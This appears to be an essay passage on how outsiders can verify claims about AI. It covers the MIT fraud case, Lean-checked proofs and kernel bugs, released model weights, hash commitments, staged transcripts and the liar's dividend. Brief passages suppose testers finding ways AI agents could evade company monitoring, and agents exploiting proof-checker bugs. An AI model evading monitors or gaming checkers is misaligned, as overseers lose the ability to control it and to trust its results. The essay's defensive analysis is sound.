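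In May 2025 MIT disowned Toner-Rodgers's paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said the same in a joint statement. Toner-Rodgers told other students that he had used real data and had faked only the company's permission to use it. Corning and 3M, two of the few American companies that might fit the paper's description of the company, told Dugan and Lahart that they had neither run such an experiment nor given him data.

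The professors began to investigate after an email from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego who had read the paper. Elkan thought the technology sounded too good for its supposed date. He also wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it.

Other evidence could have exposed the problem earlier. A draft from April 2024 divided the scientists into 421 teams, but one from that September divided them into 221. A materials scientist might also have objected to the methods. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, published on The BS Detector by a blogger trained in materials science, points out that the paper used one measure of novelty for materials as different as metals and polymers, and that one of its graphs closely resembled a graph in a paper on drugs. The blogger had not read the paper when it was new, and such flaws are easier to see in hindsight.

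The simplest check would have been to contact Corning independently, for example by calling its main number. A UN agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the web address corningresearch.com. It is not publicly known what he did with it, but an email from that address could have looked like confirmation from Corning, and a call to the main number would have avoided that risk.

People who favour in-person evidence can reply that the economists met the wrong people. An adviser who visited the laboratory and talked to a few of its scientists would probably have found that the story was false. This is a good reply, but it makes the rule much more demanding, because someone must now go and see what the claim describes. Meeting the person who makes the claim may only make you more willing to believe it.

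### Four retellings

Nobody can be present for most of what matters. Danjou's rule would limit a person's beliefs about new things to what they have been present for. Most people would relax the rule and accept reports from friends, who heard them from other friends.

Suppose that each retelling is reliable nine times in ten. The chance that a report survives n retellings intact is then 0.9ⁿ.

| Retellings | Chance that the report is intact |
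|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 7 | 48% |

A report four retellings away is therefore reliable about two times in three, even though everyone in the chain was fairly careful and nobody lied. Each person would have to get it right about 98.7% of the time for the report to be 95% reliable.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. Real chains may be more accurate, because a listener who knows the subject can catch an error, or less accurate, because people embellish good stories. Two people who heard the same account through separate chains can also compare versions, and if they agree on an unusual detail, it is probably right.

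Written and recorded evidence avoids the problem because a distant reader can go back to the original. A reader who opens MIT's statement on its own website is one step from the source, however many people passed on the link. The strict response loses this advantage, so it may replace a small risk of fabrication with a larger risk of ordinary error.

### Those who can't attend

Some people can't travel to a meeting or can't afford to. In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that people who could not prove their identity online would have to visit an office instead of phoning. Its reasons had little to do with AI. An internal memo that Popular Information published predicted 75,000 to 85,000 extra visitors a week. Many of them would have been old or disabled. The agency abandoned most of the plan within about a month.

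Some people avoid meeting in person because it would put them at risk. A dissident may be safe only while nobody can connect a face to the account, and an employee who reports misconduct at an AI company may lose their job if a colleague sees the meeting. A trusted reporter can sometimes meet such a person and keep their name secret, but readers then have to rely on the reporter. Witnesses in court can seldom keep their names secret.

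People who believe only those they meet hear mostly from their own circle. Suppose an AI tool has saved time for 20% of all workers but 70% of programmers. A programmer who asks five fellow programmers will get a rough answer near 70%, and asking fifty will make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to the 20% for all workers. Online sources can correct this bias because they include people outside the circle, but only if those people are real.

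### Carrying one meeting online

A personhood credential is a digital token which shows that an account belongs to a real and distinct human without naming that human. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An organisation gives each person at most one credential, and websites can't use it to trace people or link their accounts. In one common design it works like this:

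1. Enrolment. The person visits an office or a scanning device, which checks that they are human and have not enrolled before. Their phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a matching public code to its list.
2. Proof without naming. When the person joins a website, the phone proves mathematically that it holds the secret behind one of the codes on the list. The proof does not reveal which one.
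3. One per person. The phone also sends the website a tag, which is a hash of the secret number and the website's name. The same person always produces the same tag on that site, so the site can refuse a second account. The tag for any other site looks unrelated.

Such a credential might have helped Betts, a newcomer to Reddit whose account was banned within a day, apparently because automated filters flagged him as a spammer or a bot. If Reddit had accepted only one account per credential, the Zurich researchers would have needed 34 people for their 34 accounts.

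The largest system of this kind is World, which Sam Altman co-founded. Its scanning device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and compares them with those of everyone already enrolled. The comparison has to be extremely accurate, because with 20 million people enrolled, a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 20 false matches for every newcomer. For the system to wrongly reject fewer than one newcomer in 100, the rate would have to be below about one in two billion.

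TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that World had scanned fewer than 20 million people, far short of Altman's goal of a billion. Several governments have restricted it, and in January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority stopped it from paying people for scans. European governments have to offer their citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets are mainly for showing official identity documents, but they could support similar proofs.

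A credential proves less than the meeting it came from, because its owner can lend or sell it. In 2023 the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya were selling World IDs, some for $30 or less. At $30 each, 400 accounts would cost $12,000, which a paid influence campaign could easily afford, while a million would cost $30 million. Credentials would be more effective against huge numbers of accounts, like the million that one researcher registered on Moltbook, than against small, well-funded campaigns. One person may also collect several credentials if more than one organisation issues them.

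A verified human can still lie or paste in text from a chatbot. A credential can show at most that some enrolled person's account published a post. That would help a reader count how many people seem to hold an opinion, but not decide whether any of them is right.

### Testing whether presence helps

Researchers could test whether being present helps people judge claims about AI systems more accurately. Speakers would make claims that the researchers already know to be true or false. For example, a hidden operator would control the robot in half of the robot demonstrations. Volunteers would be randomly assigned to see a demonstration in person, on a live video call or in a recording. Half of those in the room and half of those on the call would be allowed to ask questions and choose tasks.

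Each group would have to make about 1,100 judgements to reliably distinguish 60% accuracy from the usual 54%, and more if the same people made many of them. If people in the room did better than people who asked the same sort of questions by video, the improvement would come from being there in person. A call to the right person would work nearly as well as travelling to meet them if the questions made all the difference. The researchers should also record how confident people felt, because a meeting that made them surer without making them more accurate would do harm.

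Employers could run a simpler test of their own hiring by randomly assigning candidates to a final interview in person or by video, then counting how many hires in each group were found within a year to have lied about their identity or skills.

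## Which claims about AI can be checked without trusting the speaker

Some claims about AI come with evidence that a stranger can test, so it hardly matters who made them or where they appeared. In the best example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude.

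Alpöge announced the result in a short note on his own website. Anyone could have written such a note, and people have often wrongly believed they had proved this conjecture. Someone who had made an earlier attempt conceded in the Zulip Chat Archive, after others had tested it, that the first version was more of a sketch. But Alpöge's note linked to a machine-checked proof, in which a small, trusted program can verify every step. Within a day, mathematicians at other institutions had run that check themselves.

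### What Lean checks

Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A proof in Lean has to include every step, even those that a journal proof would leave for experts to fill in.

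1. Statement. The author writes the theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.
2. Proof. The author, who may be a person or an AI model, writes instructions that Lean expands into a long chain of elementary steps.
3. Check. A small program called the kernel goes through the chain and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

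Only the kernel, which performs the final check, has to work correctly. Even if the author is incompetent or dishonest and the software that expands the instructions is full of bugs, the kernel should still reject a false proof. The likelihood ratio for a proof that passes is therefore extremely high, because a false theorem could pass only through a fault in the kernel.

### The statement, the axioms and the checker

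The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what the headline claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error would do little harm, since nobody could prove a false statement. An error that makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the easier statement.

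A proof can also cover less than readers assume. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that the papers "came with Lean code" would have overestimated how much had been checked.

The Riemann hypothesis is easier to confirm because its statement is short. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

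If ζ(s) = 0, where s is a complex number other than 1 and is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and this is the hypothesis as textbooks give it. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so the statement excludes that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so nobody wrote the statement to suit Alpöge's proof.

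A reader should also check the axioms, which are the assumptions a proof starts from. A cheat could add the theorem as an axiom, or leave a gap and mark it with the word "sorry", which lets Lean continue despite the gap. Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on, which would expose both tricks. For Alpöge's theorems, it prints only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as the same.

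Lean's kernel has been harder to take on trust since July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's disproof was wrong, but it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a missing check in the kernel and an unrelated bug in a week-old copy of nanoda. The nanoda bug had already been fixed in the current version, and Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

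Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, cited the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and he compared using them to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some evidence against this view. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI model specialised in security to search the kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught all the ones he found. However, he was deliberately looking for mistakes, and the Collatz case shows that a determined author may find a proof that exploits bugs in two checkers at once.

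Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote con-leche under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Lean's official kernel verified the proof about con-leche, and the Riemann proof also passed nanoda, which Claude did not write, so the evidence does not rest only on Claude checking its own work.

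People had also begun to worry that AI agents would exploit a kernel bug when the real proof was too hard. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

### How outsiders certified the proof

On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified Alpöge's proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines and got the same exported file. Two tools confirmed that the theorem in that file exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and several checkers accepted the proof. The volunteers ran these checkers on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them.

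Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check run on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof checker nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. Four days later, researchers at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein checked with six kernels in five hours.

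Checking the proof is easier than finding it, but it takes more memory than an ordinary laptop has. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof as a 7.7 GB download that unpacks to about 62 GB. The fastest checker needs about 50 GB of memory and took under four minutes on a machine that could run 64 tasks at once. Anyone can rent such a machine for a few dollars. Compiling the original files is more demanding. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof of 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile it only after the company gave him access to a machine with 500 GB.

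Most people will never run these checks and will have to trust those who did. That is still much safer than trusting Alpöge alone, because the checkers work at different institutions and any of them could have become famous by finding an error. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, but this matters less because they published what others need to repeat the checks without it.

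A valid proof doesn't show who found it. Alpöge writes that he guided the approach and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This is testimony from an employee of the company that sells Claude, but the length of the proof supports part of it. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. At that rate, this proof's 17 million lines would take 680 work-years, so software must have written nearly all of the Lean text. The length is much weaker evidence about who had the ideas. Only tests of the same model on comparable problems would show how much it can do without Alpöge.

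### Published weights

Claims about AI are more often test results than theorems. If a company announces that its model scored 90% on some test, the best way to check is to run the test again. Outsiders can do this without the company's help if it has published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers.

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small company, HyperWrite, released the weights of Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. He had started from one of Meta's Llama models and said he had trained it to notice and correct its own mistakes. Within days Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, found that the published weights did worse than the original Llama model.

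Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload, and he let some testers use a version on a private server. That version did better, but outsiders couldn't see what was running there. Some users noticed signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied this. About a month later he published new weights and his test code, and acknowledged that a bug in that code had inflated some of the original scores.

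Outsiders could test the published weights in days, while the argument about the server went on longer because it depended on one person's word. Testing the weights was also fairly cheap, because a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which fits on two of the chips then common in data centres. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 GB at the same precision, so fewer people can afford to check it.

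A repeated test can still mislead if the questions were in the training data, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same high score every time. Testers can avoid this by writing new questions after the weights are released.

Most people use AI models through a company's servers, where they face the same problem as Shumer's testers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that users can't check which model is answering them, so a service might secretly substitute a cheaper one. The company's researchers built a prototype, FlashProve, that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then attach to each answer a mathematical proof that this model produced it. Such proofs can keep the model's weights secret. A system like this could have settled the argument about Shumer's server. Its overhead is still 70 to 95 times, according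 to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That is too much for everyday conversations, but perhaps not for checking a disputed test score.

### Testers who need permission

Companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, and the weights would not show how a company uses a model, which is much of what matters for safety. Outsiders can examine the weights or how the model is used only if the company gives them access.

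Suppose a company uses software to monitor the AI agents working on its own systems, and invites two outside researchers to look for weaknesses in the software. After a few weeks, they report several ways an agent could avoid monitoring.

Readers have to trust that the two researchers reported honestly and that the company showed them the system it actually uses. This is much easier to believe when testers find flaws than when they find none, because a company has every reason to object to a flaw that doesn't exist, while a clean report may mean only that the testers ran out of time. A clean report is also better evidence against many flaws than against a single serious one. If testers have an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw, they would miss all the flaws in a system with five about 3% of the time, but they would miss a single flaw half the time.

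The result also goes out of date. If the company later says it has fixed the flaws, readers can't check that claim until somebody tests the software again. Another test would take more of the specialists' time, and the company could refuse it.

### Committing to a text before revealing it

Sutherland's page lists a hash of the exported proof, so everyone who downloads it can confirm that they are checking the same 62 GB. A hash can also show that a text existed on a certain date, even if nobody else had read it by then.

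Suppose an engineer learns in January that her company plans to release a model that failed a safety test. She isn't ready to speak, but she wants to be able to show later that she knew.

1. She writes down exactly what she knows and adds a long string of random characters.
2. She computes the hash of the whole text and posts it in a public place where she can't change the date.
3. In June, after the release, she publishes the text and the random characters.
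4. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the one from January.

If the two hashes match, the text existed in January and has not changed since. Sutherland's hash has 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. The random characters protect her in the meantime. Without them, a suspicious employer could hash a few thousand likely sentences and see whether any matched.

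The method is free, but it proves only the date and the exact wording. The engineer could have made up the failed test in January as easily as in June. A commitment helps most when the text contains details an outsider could hardly have guessed, such as the release date and the model's exact scores.

A correct prediction doesn't prove that someone has inside knowledge. Someone with none could pick ten yes-or-no questions about next year's AI models, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. He could use a program to write out every set and post a hash of each from hundreds of obscure accounts. A year later, he could publish the one text that got everything right and not mention the other 1,023.

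Everyone who checks the hash will find that it matches. But the perfect forecast is no evidence that this man knew anything, because he was certain to have one to show. Readers will probably be impressed anyway, because a single random guess would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being perfect.

He doesn't need to cover every possibility. If each prediction has a chance p of coming true, independently of the others, and he commits to n of them, the chance that he will have at least one success to reveal is

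1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Someone who commits to 100 independent predictions, each with a 1% chance of coming true, has a 63% chance of getting at least one right and can seem to have foreseen the event by revealing only that prediction. With 300 predictions, the chance rises to 95%.

To guard against selective disclosure, a forecaster can number all their commitments on a single public list and promise to reveal every one. Readers should discount anyone who reveals only some. However, readers can't rule out that an anonymous forecaster has other lists under other names. A commitment is therefore most useful when it comes from a company or person with a single known identity, which means readers still need some of the trust that the hash was supposed to replace.

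### Screenshots, share links and signed transcripts

Much of the evidence people post about AI consists of screenshots of conversations. In 2026, screenshots circulated that seemed to show the customer-service chatbots of McDonald's and Chipotle doing work unrelated to food, such as writing code. Fast Company reported that they were fake. People can fake such screenshots without AI, because every major web browser has a tool for changing the text on a page.

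Readers can check a screenshot of a chatbot's answer by asking the chatbot the same question. A different answer is evidence against the screenshot but doesn't prove it fake, because chatbots vary their answers and the company may have changed the bot after the screenshot spread. If a bot gives a strange answer one time in 20, someone who asks 20 times still has about a 36% chance of never seeing it.

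An unaltered screenshot can be just as misleading as an altered one. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a screenshot of Lean with blue ticks beside a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The proof exploits a bug outside Lean's kernel, but anyone who saw only the screenshot would think Lean had verified the proof.

Better ways of sharing a conversation exist or are within reach:

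| Evidence | What it shows | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Almost nothing | The person who posted it |
| Share link on the provider's site | The provider has this conversation on its servers | The provider, and the user's account of the set-up |
| Transcript signed by the provider | The provider vouches for this exact text | The provider, and the user for anything the transcript leaves out |
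| Proof that a particular model answered | That model produced this answer | That the proof covers everything the model was given |

A share link is free and takes seconds to check. To fake one, a forger would have to break into the provider's website or get readers to open a lookalike address. Readers should still notice what kind of page they have opened, because the address shows where the page is stored, not whether anyone checked its content. APO Initiative's *Lean 4 Formalization of APO-RH Proven Results* (2026), a page on Claude's website, reports more than 20 verified theorems from a project on the Riemann hypothesis, but has the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified" at the top.

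Links also stop working when a user or a company deletes the page. If providers signed transcripts, anyone who kept a copy could still check the signature, even if the provider later regretted signing it.

None of this prevents staging. Chatbots follow instructions that don't appear in the conversation, including those a user has saved in the settings. Suppose a user saves an instruction to answer any question about weekends by describing a secret escape to another server. He then asks the bot about its weekend in a new conversation and shares the link. A signature or a proof would confirm that the conversation is genuine, but the bot's answer shows only that it follows instructions. The same is true of the Moltbook bot whose owner had told it to post a plan to overthrow humanity.

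A user can get a similar effect by asking the same question many times. If a model gives an alarming answer once in 100 tries, someone who asks 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one to share. The transcript is again genuine, but readers will mistake a rare answer for a typical one.

Providers could make staging much harder by including the user's saved instructions in what they sign. Those instructions may contain private details, so a provider could instead add a line saying that hidden instructions were in use. Anyone who wants others to believe a surprising transcript should publish the full set-up, name the exact version of the model and say how many times they tried. Other people can then repeat the conversation as long as the provider keeps that version running.

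### The cryptography announcement

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates, so the public can't check the claim in any of the ways described above. Withholding the methods was reasonable, because publishing them would help attackers before anyone could replace the weak systems.

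Each company published the statement on its own website, so there is no real doubt about who made the claim. To judge whether it is true, readers depend on the two companies and on government agencies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already warned on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

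These sources are less independent than they look, because the information went from the companies to the American government and from there to Britain. If the British experts only repeated what the NSA had told them, their confirmation adds little. The actions of the companies and agencies are better evidence. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography, and the two companies brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses very probably exist, because otherwise these steps would be an expensive and embarrassing mistake.

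There is less evidence that the two companies made their discoveries separately, or of how much of the work their models did. Whitehouse referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. Readers have little besides the companies' word on these points, and both companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

The companies could show their ability without giving away the method, as mathematicians did in the sixteenth century. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia accepted a public contest in which his rival set him 30 problems, most or all of them cubic equations. He solved them all and kept his method secret for years. The contest worked because cubic equations were very hard to solve, but anyone could check a solution by putting it back into the equation.

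The same approach works for many problems in cryptography. One example is splitting a large number into its prime factors, though the companies have not said whether the weaknesses are related to factoring.

1. An outsider secretly picks two very large prime numbers at random, multiplies them and gives the company only the product.
2. The company finds the two primes and sends them back.
3. Anyone can multiply them and see whether they give the right product.

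With small numbers, the outsider might send 8,051, and the company would answer 83 and 97. With primes hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method could find the answer in a reasonable time, so a correct answer would show that the company can do something new without revealing how. The outsider has to choose the numbers, because a company that chose its own would already know the factors.

A public challenge would reveal which kind of cryptography is weak, which the companies are also keeping secret. They could instead take challenges privately from several respected cryptographers, but the public would then have to trust the cryptographers. A full-scale challenge might also be impossible, because a weakness can make an attack a thousand times faster and still leave it too slow to carry out. The company could then solve only a smaller version of the problem. Even a correct answer would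 not show whether a person or an AI model had found the method.

The companies could also publish a hash of their methods now and reveal the text once the danger has passed. This would prove what they knew in December 2026, and it would put no one at risk if they added enough random characters to the text before hashing it. Their joint statement does not include a hash.

Signatures on photographs and transcripts are only as hard to forge as the underlying cryptography is to break. Because of the secrecy, readers can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any signatures now in use.

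### The claims that remain out of reach

Of the five kinds of claim about AI, claims about what a system can do benefit most from hard-to-fake evidence. Outsiders can check a proof, rerun a test on published weights or set a challenge. They can also check what a named person said if that person posted it on their own website or signed it, though the person may have said something else in private.

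Readers can only partly check a claim about what an AI system did on one past occasion. A signed record that includes the full set-up would be good evidence, but few such records exist, and repeating the conversation shows only what the system does now.

Claims about what happens inside a company mostly can't be checked. Testers see only what the company lets them see, and an employee's hash of an accusation proves its date but not that it is true. Claims about what people think can't be checked at all, because no proof or signature can show that someone means what they post.

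## What general doubt does to belief in true reports

Readers cannot check most claims about AI, so they need some default level of doubt. Ferrara describes two mistakes they can make, credulity (believing convincing fakes) and cynicism (believing nothing, including true evidence). People who argue for ignoring online content assume that cynicism is the less harmful mistake, but critics think cynicism harms people more than the fakes do.

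### The liar's dividend

In September 2025, President Trump said AI had made a video of someone throwing items from the White House, after his team had indicated the video was real. The Associated Press reported this in an article cited by *CivicBench* (2026), a study of software for detecting AI-made political videos.

In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. Someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake, and even people who don't quite believe this may become too unsure to hold the person to account. Chesney and Citron pointed out that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so teaching people about fakes can also help liars.

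*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) distinguishes two ways a politician can benefit from calling true reports fake. One is to create uncertainty. In 2017, when pictures showed police violence in Catalonia, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said, "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012". He didn't have to show that any particular picture was false. The other way is to rally supporters against an enemy. When recordings emerged of the American mayor Jim Fouts making derogatory remarks about women and Black people, he accused his opponents of releasing "phony" tapes, although experts had confirmed the recordings were real. Such an accusation gives supporters a reason to stay loyal, whether or not they believe it.

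Schiff and colleagues tested both strategies in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement that blamed misinformation. Some statements stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others attacked the politician's opponents.

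When people had read about the scandal, statements that created uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and statements that rallied supporters raised it by 0.21. Political psychologists usually consider an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the opposing party became more favourable to the politician.

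In a separate experiment, blaming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but it did not do significantly better than a plain denial. Politicians have always been able to issue denials, so these results don't show that deepfakes have made lying more effective. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better now than they used to, which their experiment could not test. In another experiment, they found that fact-checking could eliminate the liar's gain.

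### Does video still resist denial?

Two of the five experiments also showed some participants the scandal on video. Calling the video a deepfake to create uncertainty did not significantly raise support in either experiment. Rallying supporters failed to raise support in February 2021 but raised it by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

Greater awareness of deepfakes may explain the change, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8%. But the second experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have felt more loyal to their parties, and its participants came through a different website.

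Newer evidence suggests that video is easier to deny than these results imply. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake.

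On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they blamed a deepfake, but 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. The difference is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage over apologising that Schiff and colleagues found for written scandals.

Much of this gap probably comes from the apology. A politician who apologises for speaking drunk has confirmed the accusation, and people think less of their leadership. The researchers estimated that only about a sixth of the effect came from participants thinking the video was fake. Most participants were students, who knew little about the politicians and could not vote for them. The experiment shows that a denial can make people doubt a genuine video, but it can't show whether a denial works better than saying nothing.

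A case from Sudan gives some support to each side. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a tweet by a public figure named Ardol, who claimed that AI had generated a recording. Most commenters rejected the claim, partly because the recording contained inside jokes and local jargon that they thought AI could not produce. Yet their comments showed more uncertainty than comments on a tweet containing an actual deepfake. The commenters' reasoning will become less reliable as AI models get better at jargon.

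Video therefore seems somewhat hard to deny convincingly, though probably less so than in 2021. A good test would repeat the experiments by Schiff and colleagues with today's viewers and include politicians who stay silent.

### Warnings and labels

If the dividend grows with awareness of deepfakes, warnings about them could do harm. Schiff and colleagues cite two survey experiments that John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported in 2022. General warnings about deepfakes did not help people identify altered videos, but made them more likely to think real videos were fake. Grohmann and colleagues cite similar findings that warnings about misinformation can make accurate news seem less credible.

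This is a bad result because people become more reluctant to believe anything without getting better at telling real from fake. Suppose they believe 70% of real videos and 50% of fakes, and a warning lowers these figures to 55% and 35%. They now fall for fewer fakes, but they also believe fewer real videos, and the gap is still 20 percentage points. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of lessons about generative AI, has the more useful goal of helping people tell genuine news from false news.

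Some warnings do seem to protect people. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a chatbot tried to change participants' minds in conversation, and those who had first read a general warning were harder to persuade. However, resisting a chatbot's arguments is a different skill from judging a recording, and resisting only helps people when the chatbot is wrong.

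A label makes people doubt one item instead of everything. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a large, representative sample of British adults. When a text about a policy carried an AI label, people thought it less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but their support for the policy and their concern about online misinformation did not change significantly. The label reduced perceived accuracy less when people's attention had been drawn to AI writing beforehand, perhaps because they had begun to doubt the unlabelled texts too.

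Labels may have even less effect on persuasion. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label credited AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the labels. Being equally persuaded under either label is reasonable if the messages were mainly arguments, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them, but it would be less reasonable with a photograph of a riot.

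### A quiz for newspaper readers

Surveys measure what people believe just after reading a warning, but not what they do later. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues followed readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper, for months after a quiz about AI-made images.

1. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two quizzes, which the newspaper assigned at random.
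2. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-made. The other group had to name the countries where similar pictures had been taken.
3. Both groups then answered questions about misinformation and how far they trusted various news sources.
4. For about 6,000 readers, the researchers could also track visits to the newspaper's website and cancelled subscriptions.

The AI quiz was so hard that readers got only 28% of the answers right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Concern about misinformation rose by about 0.3 standard deviations among those who took it, and their trust in every source in the survey, including the newspaper, fell slightly. The overall drop in trust is 0.05 standard deviations in the researchers' slides from July 2026 and 0.1 in the abstract of Campante and colleagues' working paper.

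These readers nevertheless used the newspaper more. Over the next three days, their daily visits rose by 2.5% relative to the other group's. After five months, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the other group.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes all news sources less accurate, but harms careful ones less. Suppose a newspaper's error rate rises from 2% to 4% while a social media feed's rises from 20% to 40%. Readers should trust both less, but the newspaper's advantage in accuracy doubles from 18 percentage points to 36, so the newspaper becomes more useful to them.

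The experiment supports the view that readers should judge sources instead of files. It also supports one premise of the strict response, since even these readers could barely pick out the AI-made pictures, but they did not give up on online news as a result. It offers only indirect support for signed records, in that a newspaper has a commercial reason to show readers that it can tell real pictures from fakes.

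Trust in the newspaper fell by about 0.02 points, a tiny drop on a scale where the newspaper averaged 2.9 out of 3. Critics of general doubt can object that the quiz gave no evidence that the newspaper had published a fake, but the drop may be justified because forgers can fool newspapers too.

The results may not apply to people who have no newspaper they trust. About 94% of the participants were already subscribers, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while visits by light readers did not measurably change. A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no difference between the groups in concern about misinformation. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

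### Netanyahu counts his fingers

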